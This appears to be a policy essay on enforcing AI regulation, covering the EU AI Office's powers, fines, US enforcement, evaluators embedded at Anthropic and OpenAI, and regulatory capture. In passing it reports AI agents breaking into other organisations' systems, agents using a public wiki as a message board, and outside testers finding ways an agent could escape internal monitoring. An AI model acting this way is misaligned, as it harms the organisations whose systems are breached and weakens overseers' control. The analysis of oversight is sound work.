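A second incident raised the same doubt. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used DseWiki, a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said OpenAI had filed an incident report, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks. If they waited that long to tell the AI Office, the delay could itself be a violation, but only OpenAI and the Commission know when the incident report was filed.

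*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) describes three reporting channels that don't depend on the firm's honesty. Anyone can complain about an AI system that the AI Office supervises, people who work with providers can send confidential tips, and firms that build products on a model can report the model's provider. In the triage case, the adapting firm could report the developer through the third channel if the developer had hidden known failures. The patient would have to complain elsewhere, because the AI Office mainly supervises systems made by the same company as the underlying model, and two companies made the triage tool.

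An employee's tip may be the only way for a regulator to learn about a decision like OpenAI's restart of its tests on 7 July. Keeping tips confidential helps, but an engineer in San Francisco would probably have to rely on American law if her employer identified and fired her.

### Demanding answers

The AI Office usually begins with informal talks, which the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". The Commission describes them as its first tool of choice and says the Office may use its formal powers where they are not enough. Talks are quick, and a firm's engineers may speak more freely in them than its lawyers would in a formal reply, but the firm can decline to answer a question without breaking any rule.

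Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. A firm's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the firm stays fully responsible for what they write.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Some reports give 29 August or 1 September, but those are dates when the Commission discussed the requests. Its vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, had told Euractiv by 26 August that they had gone out that week. She posted about them on LinkedIn the following weekend, and on 1 September the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies, according to The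 Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). MLex adds that the companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia.

According to Euractiv, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, especially those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety. Virkkunen asked how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release.

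The Commission did not name the recipients. Cornelißen cites a report that most had not been in informal contact with the AI Office, which would seem to exclude OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, however, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described requests to both companies after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent the requests because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

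Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) shows that the Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype, so OpenAI can argue that it was never on the market. That argument is weaker for Sol, the company's flagship, which *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) names as one of the two models involved. The Commission could also treat the break-in as evidence of how well OpenAI secures the models it sells.

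Providers may also have a defence for older models. They generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A provider may therefore have to answer for its newer models before its older ones.

Firms can also give inadequate answers to requests. Sorainen (2026) reports that, in a case under a different EU law, the Commission preliminarily found that the online retailer Temu had failed to comply with several requests and might have obstructed its investigation. According to Euractiv, the AI Office would send a second request before fining a firm for not responding. The Act seems to allow a fine after the first request, and a provider that expects a second has little reason to answer the first quickly.

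### Testing the model

If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can run its own tests on the model after consulting a board of national representatives. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted less than two weeks before enforcement began, gives testers unusually good access. The Commission can ask for access to a model's source code, its weights, the computers it runs on and everything the provider's employees can reach. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record the tests, because a company that saw the questions could train its model to pass them. The Commission decides for itself what to examine, whereas the reviewers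 from METR and Redwood Research had to agree with OpenAI on what they could examine after the break-in.

The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it has to consider any contracts they have had with the provider or its competitors during at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably wise, because the evaluators with the most experience of advanced models got much of it by working with the companies that make them.

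Staffing is the more obvious constraint. Stan reports that the evaluation unit has 36 people, or roughly one for each company that received a request. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* puts the number working on AI safety across the whole Office at 40. A Pour Demain report, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The EU's cybersecurity agency can help, and by September it was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen.

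Thirty-six people can still do useful work, as the METR and Redwood team was far smaller and learned a good deal about the break-in. But a regulator that wants to fine a company also has to prove its findings against the company's lawyers. If three or four firms had serious incidents in the same month, the unit would have to choose which to investigate.

### Ordering a correction

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request that a provider comply with its documentation and copyright duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The size of the testing unit therefore also limits how often the Commission can request these measures.

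Before making a request, the AI Office may open a formal dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence points to a violation, the procedural rules let the Commission act before it opens a formal case, and it can keep a model off the market while it investigates.

On 11 September Regnier said that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned recalls. A provider would find it hard to recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, since it can't delete their copies. It could easily withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but hospitals and businesses that depend on the model would lose it overnight. Providers can guess that the Commission will hesitate to cut off those users, so the threat of a recall is most believable when the danger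 is obvious or customers can easily switch to another model.

### Fines that courts cancel or nobody collects

The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The grounds include breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading information, refusing access for an evaluation and ignoring a requested measure. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. Outside lawyers and experts acting for the provider can normally see the Commission's full file.

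The provider can then go to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of the violation to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years plus any time in court. Once the decision is final, the Commission has another five years to collect.

The AI Office has not announced a fine, so privacy cases are the best available guide. In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for how it used personal data to train ChatGPT. OpenAI said the fine was nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period. A court in Rome suspended the fine in 2025 and annulled it in March 2026. Ireland's authority has fined technology companies several billion euros, but appeals have delayed payment of most of that amount.

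Clearview AI, an American company, built a search engine for faces from billions of photographs copied from the internet. Between 2022 and 2024, authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined it a total of €95.7 million, including €5.2 million for not complying with France's first decision. The company has no office in the EU and denied that EU law applied to it. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb said that the authorities had still found no way to enforce the fines, and filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers.

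Britain fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine the next year, ruling that the British regulator had no jurisdiction because only foreign police forces and similar bodies used the company's service. In October 2025 a higher tribunal disagreed and sent the case back. More than three years after the fine, the parties were still arguing about jurisdiction and had not yet turned to what Clearview owed.

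A law can cover foreign firms without giving the regulator any practical way to make them pay. Courts in EU countries will enforce a Commission fine against money or property there, but American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' penalties. Non-EU providers generally have to appoint a representative in the EU whom the AI Office can contact, but they may still have no assets there to seize. Unlike Clearview, OpenAI and Google have offices and many paying customers in Europe, and they would lose those customers if they defied the Commission. The Act will probably be least effective against a foreign developer that publishes a model for free download and earns nothing in Europe.

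### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a firm with a turnover of €10 billion can save €50 million by skipping legally required safety tests. The Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of turnover, or €300 million. If the firm cares only about money, it will run the tests when the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it is larger than the saving. Even if the Commission always imposes the maximum, that chance has to be more than one in six. If the firm expects a fine of €100 million, the chance has to be more than one in two.

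That chance depends on every step. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the AI Office learns of 50 per cent of such violations and gets enough evidence in 60 per cent of those cases. It imposes a fine in 70 per cent of the cases that remain, and 80 per cent of the fines survive appeal and are paid. The chance is then 16.8 per cent and the expected fine is €50.4 million, just more than the firm saves. If only 70 per cent of the fines survived appeal and were paid, the expected fine would drop to €44.1 million, less than the firm saves by breaking the law. But if better reporting let the Office learn of 75 per cent of violations, with the other original figures unchanged, the expected fine would rise to €75.6 million, the same as if legislators had raised the cap by half.

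American caps are usually fixed sums. The table compares them for the same firm, treating a dollar as equal to a euro.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Chance needed to outweigh a saving of 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 300 million | More than 1 in 6 |
| California's SB 53, one violation | 1 million | No chance is high enough |
| California's SB 53, 100 violations | 100 million | More than 1 in 2 |
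| A proposed federal law, one violation lasting a year | 91 million | More than 55 per cent |

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. That could deter a firm from missing a reporting deadline, since missing one saves it very little. It can't deter a firm from skipping expensive precautions unless a court counts many separate violations, and nobody yet knows how courts will count them. A fixed cap also becomes less of a threat as a company grows, unlike a penalty set as a percentage of revenue.

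Taking away the profit, as California seeks to do in its suit against OpenAI, is a weak deterrent. A firm that only has to return its €50 million profit when caught loses nothing by trying, so it would break the rule unless it was certain to be caught. With the maximum EU fine alone, a one in six chance of being caught is enough to deter the firm, and adding repayment lowers that only to one in seven.

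Firms also worry about their reputation, lawsuits and losing access to a market, so a fine can deter them even when its expected cost alone would not. Delay weakens deterrence, because a fine for a violation in 2026 might not be paid until 2032, when the executives who took the risk may have left with their bonuses.

### The national authorities

The AI Office supervises models and some of the systems built on them. National authorities supervise most other systems, including the triage tool. The European Parliamentary Research Service found that only eight of the 27 EU countries had named their single point of contact by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025. The Commission says that effective enforcement depends on countries designating national authorities and giving them enough resources.

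For now, the authorities can enforce the Act's prohibitions, such as those on manipulative systems, and its transparency rules, which require chatbots to disclose that they are machines. They can't yet enforce the high-risk duties, which were postponed to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The postponement gives slow governments time to hire inspectors, but it also removes a deadline that might have made them hurry. A hospital that buys a triage tool today won't face an inspection under the high-risk duties for about a year at the earliest.

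### Enforcement in the United States

The United States has no counterpart to the AI Office; the nearest equivalent is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against deceptive and unfair practices. In 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security, because its system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test chatbots that act as companions for children. The FTC issued these orders under a power meant for studying an industry, so it was not accusing the companies of breaking the law, though their answers could lead to a case.

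The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice unless the company has also broken a specific rule or statute. It first gets an order and can seek penalties if the company violates it. In Facebook's case, seven years passed between the order and the penalty. AI companies change their products every few months, so a process that slow would punish conduct long after most people had forgotten it.

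Political priorities can also undo a completed case. In 2024 the FTC obtained an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce detailed fake customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership and following the Trump administration's AI plan, the agency cancelled the order. It said the complaint had not shown a violation and the order unduly burdened innovation.

State attorneys general have been more active. In January 2026, California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI after its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of real people without their consent. Florida's attorney general announced an investigation of OpenAI in April and sued less than two months later, and California filed its own suit in November. Attorneys general can demand documents and use existing consumer laws. But each state's office has to prepare a case against a company that can afford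 far more lawyers, and it usually starts work only after people have been hurt. Many attorneys general are also elected, which gives them a reason to pursue well-known companies and may lead them to overlook little-known ones, such as a maker of hiring software.

The federal government can move quickly when it sees a threat to national security. In June 2026 it used export controls to block Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Cornelißen cites as a sign of how fast a model can become unavailable. Export controls were not designed to protect someone a chatbot has misled about a medicine.

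Two federal proposals would fill part of the gap. One is a bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). A daily penalty gives a firm a strong reason to fix a continuing problem, but much less reason to avoid a single dangerous test that lasts a weekend.

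Senate negotiators have also discussed a duty of care, under which AI companies would have to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof of this, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), a Reuters report. A regulator with this power could have asked OpenAI in June to justify its containment, before the break-in at Hugging Face. The secretary would need a staff of testers to judge whether the proof was good enough, much like the staff the AI Office is trying to build.

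### The case against strict enforcement

Companies argue that strict enforcement delays useful products. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reports that nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked the Commission in July 2025 to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's competitiveness. The Commission did not agree to a general pause then, but the postponement of the high-risk duties gave the executives part of what they wanted.

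There is some evidence that abrupt enforcement disrupts people's work. In the spring of 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub fell by around half in the first two business days and then recovered, while more Italians used tools to get around the block. ChatGPT returned after OpenAI made several changes the authority had asked for, including giving clearer information about its use of data.

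The worry about large firms has better support. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied websites before and after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018. A week afterwards, sites were using 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors, and the market had become 17 per cent more concentrated, because sites tended to drop the smaller suppliers. AI rules could have a similar effect. If the paperwork costs €2 million, a firm with a turnover of €10 million spends a fifth of it on compliance, while one with €10 billion spends 0.02 per cent. The AI Act's cap on fines is also proportionally higher for small providers. For a firm with a turnover of €20 million, the maximum of €15 million is three-quarters of turnover, though the Commission must keep fines proportionate and would be unlikely to impose that much.

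These are mostly reasons to write clearer rules and to exempt small firms from the expensive ones, as California and New York do by reserving their main duties for the largest developers. They are weaker reasons to keep a rule but seldom enforce it. If one developer spends €50 million on the required tests and its rival skips them and is not punished, the rival can charge less or release its model sooner.

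## Sharing enforcement between firms and policymakers

A regulator with 36 evaluators can't watch every test at every laboratory. The firms have the models, the records and the engineers who understand them. In the triage case, the adapting firm could probably find out within days whether its tool misranks patients on heart medicines, while an inspector would first have to learn that this was something to check. But a firm that checks itself can ignore what it finds, and nobody elected it to decide how much risk other people should bear. The state has that authority, and it can fine a firm or take its product off the market. Supporters of collaboration want to combine the firms' knowledge with the state's power. One way to do this is co-regulation, in which firms help write or apply rules that a public authority approves and can enforce.

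### Persuasion backed by a threat

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that regulators should start with persuasion and escalate only if it fails. They drew enforcement as a pyramid. At its wide base, where most cases should end, the regulator explains the rule and asks for a correction. The levels above it are a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal charges, licence suspension and, at the top, licence revocation. If the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

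Persuasion takes few resources, and punishing a firm that meant to comply can make its staff stop volunteering information. But firms that care only about money will exploit a regulator that only persuades. Escalating from persuasion to punishment helps because the regulator doesn't need to know in advance which kind of firm it is dealing with.

Escalating sanctions work only if the firm believes the regulator would impose the most severe one. Suppose an inspectorate asks the adapting firm to retest its tool, which would cost €6 million. If the firm refuses, the inspectorate can fine it €1 million, and if it refuses again, the inspectorate can suspend sales, which would cost the firm €40 million. A firm that is sure the suspension would follow will agree to the first request. If the fine is the highest sanction available, the firm will pay it and save €5 million. Even the power to suspend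 sales may not be enough, because hospitals rely on the tool and the firm may put the chance of a suspension at one in ten. Its expected loss from refusing is then €5 million, including the fine, which is still cheaper than retesting. This is a good reason to give regulators many levels of sanction, since a regulator that can choose only between a warning letter and a ban will seldom risk imposing the ban.

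The method also assumes that the regulator deals with the firm repeatedly and can see how it responds. A single dangerous test may be over before the regulator can escalate.

Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which each firm writes its own rules and the state approves them and punishes violations. California's SB 53 resembles this, except that nobody has to approve a developer's safety framework.

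### Five designs compared

| Design | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Who pays the checker | Who may publish | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts, after consulting firms and others | The AI Office, and outside evaluators for the riskiest models | Taxpayers for the Office, usually the firm for the evaluators | Mainly the firm, in summary | The European Commission, under the AI Act |
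| Regulatory sandbox | Legislators, with a test plan agreed between firm and authority | A national authority | Mostly taxpayers | The authority, if the firm agrees | The authority, but not for mistakes made in good faith |
| Licensed private regulators | The government sets goals and the private regulator writes detailed rules | The private regulator | The firm | Depends on the licence | The private regulator can withdraw approval, and the government can withdraw its licence |
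| US access before release | The federal government, in terms it has not published | Federal agencies | Taxpayers | The government | The Commerce Department, through export controls |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | The firm and the evaluator, by agreement | The evaluator | The evaluator's donors or the firm | The evaluator, after the firm's redactions | Nobody, under the agreement itself |

### The EU's Code of Practice

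The AI Act describes the duties for general-purpose models only briefly, so the Commission appointed independent experts to draft a code that spells them out. Nearly a thousand companies, academics and campaigners took part in the consultation. The final text came out in July 2025, about ten weeks late. It has chapters on transparency and copyright, and one on safety and security that applies only to the most advanced models.

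The Code is much more precise than the Act. For example, the Act sets no fixed deadline for reporting a serious incident, but the Code requires a first report within two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days if it is a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days if somebody dies. Signatories must also let independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory can't find a qualified evaluator.

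Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and the Commission may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. Other providers have the same legal duties but must demonstrate compliance in some other way, and they can expect more questions. Signatories don't get the legal presumption of compliance that comes from following an official European technical standard.

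More than twenty companies had signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and none of the big Chinese developers was on the first list. Signatories will have less reason to stay in the Code if the AI Office doesn't question Meta more closely than it questions them.

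### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The AI Act requires every EU country to offer one, alone or with other countries. A firm that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith won't be fined for breaching the Act, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. At the end, the firm receives a report it can use as evidence of compliance. The maker of the triage tool could test it on old patient records, and an inspector who had seen similar tools fail might ask about heart medicines.

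Britain's financial regulator opened the best-known sandbox in 2016. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that firms raised about 15 per cent more capital after entering it than comparable firms. Investors seem to value a regulator's attention, but the study doesn't show whether customers were safer. Sandboxes also suit a small firm with a nearly finished product better than an AI laboratory whose most dangerous work happens while it is training its models.

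### Licensed private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market for regulation in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set outcomes, such as a maximum rate for a type of accident, and license private regulators to make sure AI firms achieve them. AI firms would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government could withdraw a regulator's licence if its clients missed the targets. Private regulators could also pay technical experts more than a ministry can.

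Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary version in which a developer that meets a private body's heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. He would regulate the whole firm, including models it uses only internally, because thresholds based on particular models soon go out of date. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, would also have offered certified developers some protection in court. It did not pass that year, but legislators in other states have taken up the idea.

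The protection from lawsuits is the most doubtful part of Ball's scheme. Doe, who is suing OpenAI because a man allegedly used ChatGPT while stalking her, might have no claim if OpenAI were certified. Ball can answer that a certified developer would have taken better precautions, but that is little help to a victim if the certifier was too lenient.

Certifiers have a reason to be lenient if firms choose and pay them. Credit-rating agencies, paid by bond issuers, gave high ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in 2007 and 2008. In Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own pollution auditors, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system on a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about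 80 per cent less likely to report that a factory met the standard when it didn't, and the factories then cut their pollution. The economists made these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much payment alone mattered, but a licensing law could adopt all the changes.

### Government access before release in the United States

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the federal government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement. The same month, however, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models, as Singh notes for Reuters. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models on 12 June and restored them on 1 July. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners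 at the administration's request, according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026).

An October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice. That seems right, because a company that has watched a rival lose its best products for nearly three weeks is unlikely to treat a request from the same government as optional.

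The framework therefore has the credible top sanction that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted but lacks public rules. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Some test results should stay secret, but the government has much less reason to hide the criteria. Without published criteria, companies don't know what would satisfy the government, and the public can't tell whether officials held a model back because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company.

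### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators used to test a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks come from models that a company is still using only internally. Others depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by testing the model alone.

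In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders "employee-like" access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company also signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In October Anthropic gave employee-like access to six people from METR, the nonprofit that helped examine the Hugging Face break-in. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

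The terms differ a good deal. The main source for Anthropic's terms is Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. The main sources for OpenAI's terms are Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Apollo's statements quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

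| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, tests and records, for four months (Apollo) or six weeks (Transluce) |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved |
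| Redaction | Narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable (Apollo) |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, and METR may say whether a redaction was justified | Both publish reports and can explain how redactions affected them, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

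Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This protects OpenAI from office gossip, but it would seriously hinder finding out who approved a restart like the one on 7 July.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that standards for such evaluations don't exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce says its own access isn't "employee-like". Mowshowitz thinks the programme falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive promised but is glad it exists.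 The terms have at least improved on those in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing anything.

### What the evaluators found

METR has reviewed several of the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk, and has usually agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the claim because of other evidence, including its own tests.

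In October METR reviewed the section on misalignment in Anthropic's August report. Its best guess was again that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but its most important finding is that this may change as the models improve.

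In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) added that the company's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold for such acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, but said it based this on what it expected from future models.

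Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several ways an agent could escape monitoring. They also found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning training runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models. Evaluators with enough access can evidently find faults and get some of them fixed.

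However, outsiders often can't check the evaluators' conclusions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its November assessment, saying it could help other developers speed up. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that report, not just the narrow categories it had described in October, possibly because the work began in August, before the new terms. A House of Commons committee, acting as a forum in Bovens's sense, asked about the missing evidence. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, refused to supply it but conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify.

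### Whether the evaluators are independent

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

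METR's reviews weaken the first objection, because a captured evaluator would be unlikely to have published the October findings. METR also took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The objection about staffing is stronger, because the same article says the team's work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, and they report to an agency that can punish it.

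Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate its models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding for evaluations would be better. An evaluator that sells services built on a model has a reason to want that model approved.

Transluce will send its unredacted findings to the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has followed OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the committee can stop a model's release and that its chair testified it has delayed some releases. The committee can therefore act on unfavorable findings, but it is still part of OpenAI.

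### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns regulation to its own benefit at the public's expense. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) identifies three conditions that make it more likely: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulator, and concentrated resources. AI meets all three. Policymakers who recognise how little they know ask for expert help, and the experts often work for the companies that the policymakers want to regulate.

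*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande, draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how this influence works. Fifteen described companies shaping which issues politicians discuss, 13 described lobbying and other advocacy, 10 described influence over academics, for instance through funding, and nine mentioned control over information. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that emphasise some goals at the expense of others.

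The study reports what 17 informed people believe and doesn't measure how often companies succeed. An older study by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), offers better evidence of success. They examined about 30 American federal rules and nearly 1,700 public comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that comments from businesses influenced the final rules while other comments did not. Some of those businesses may have succeeded because they had better technical arguments, which is also the usual defence of consulting them.

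The drafting of the EU's Code raised the same concern. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants could do little more than vote for questions online. The developers knew more about their models, but rules on copyright and public safety also affect people who don't develop them.

Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funding researchers independently, and making contacts between companies and officials more transparent. Ayres and Braithwaite suggested giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and the power to bring a case if the regulator won't. For AI, such a group would need to sign confidentiality terms, as METR already does.

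### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation shows what can happen when a manufacturer's own staff check its products for the regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets authorised employees of aircraft makers do much of its certification work. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings caused software called MCAS to repeatedly push their noses down.

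A 2020 investigation by a committee of the House of Representatives found that Boeing staff had discussed in 2013 presenting MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed with this approach. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded reported undue pressure. The FAA never properly examined the final version of MCAS, partly because Boeing hadn't made clear how powerful the system had become.

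Defenders of delegation point out that commercial flying became much safer over the decades in which the FAA relied on it. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. In 2020, Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who do the work, and introduced penalties for supervisors who interfere with them.

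METR and Apollo staff don't work for the companies they examine, so they are better protected than Boeing's employees were, but they face a similar problem with information. An evaluator that sees only what the company selects may never learn that a system has changed, and an employee who wants to warn the evaluator has to be on the approved list or go through the company.

### The antitrust problem

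Competitors who cooperate on safety may break competition law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement that would deprive customers of better products. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work needn't wait for one.

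The subscribers will have to show an agreement. American courts don't infer one merely because competitors take similar positions, and companies are generally free to jointly ask the government for stricter laws. But a good motive wouldn't excuse an agreement to hold back products. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

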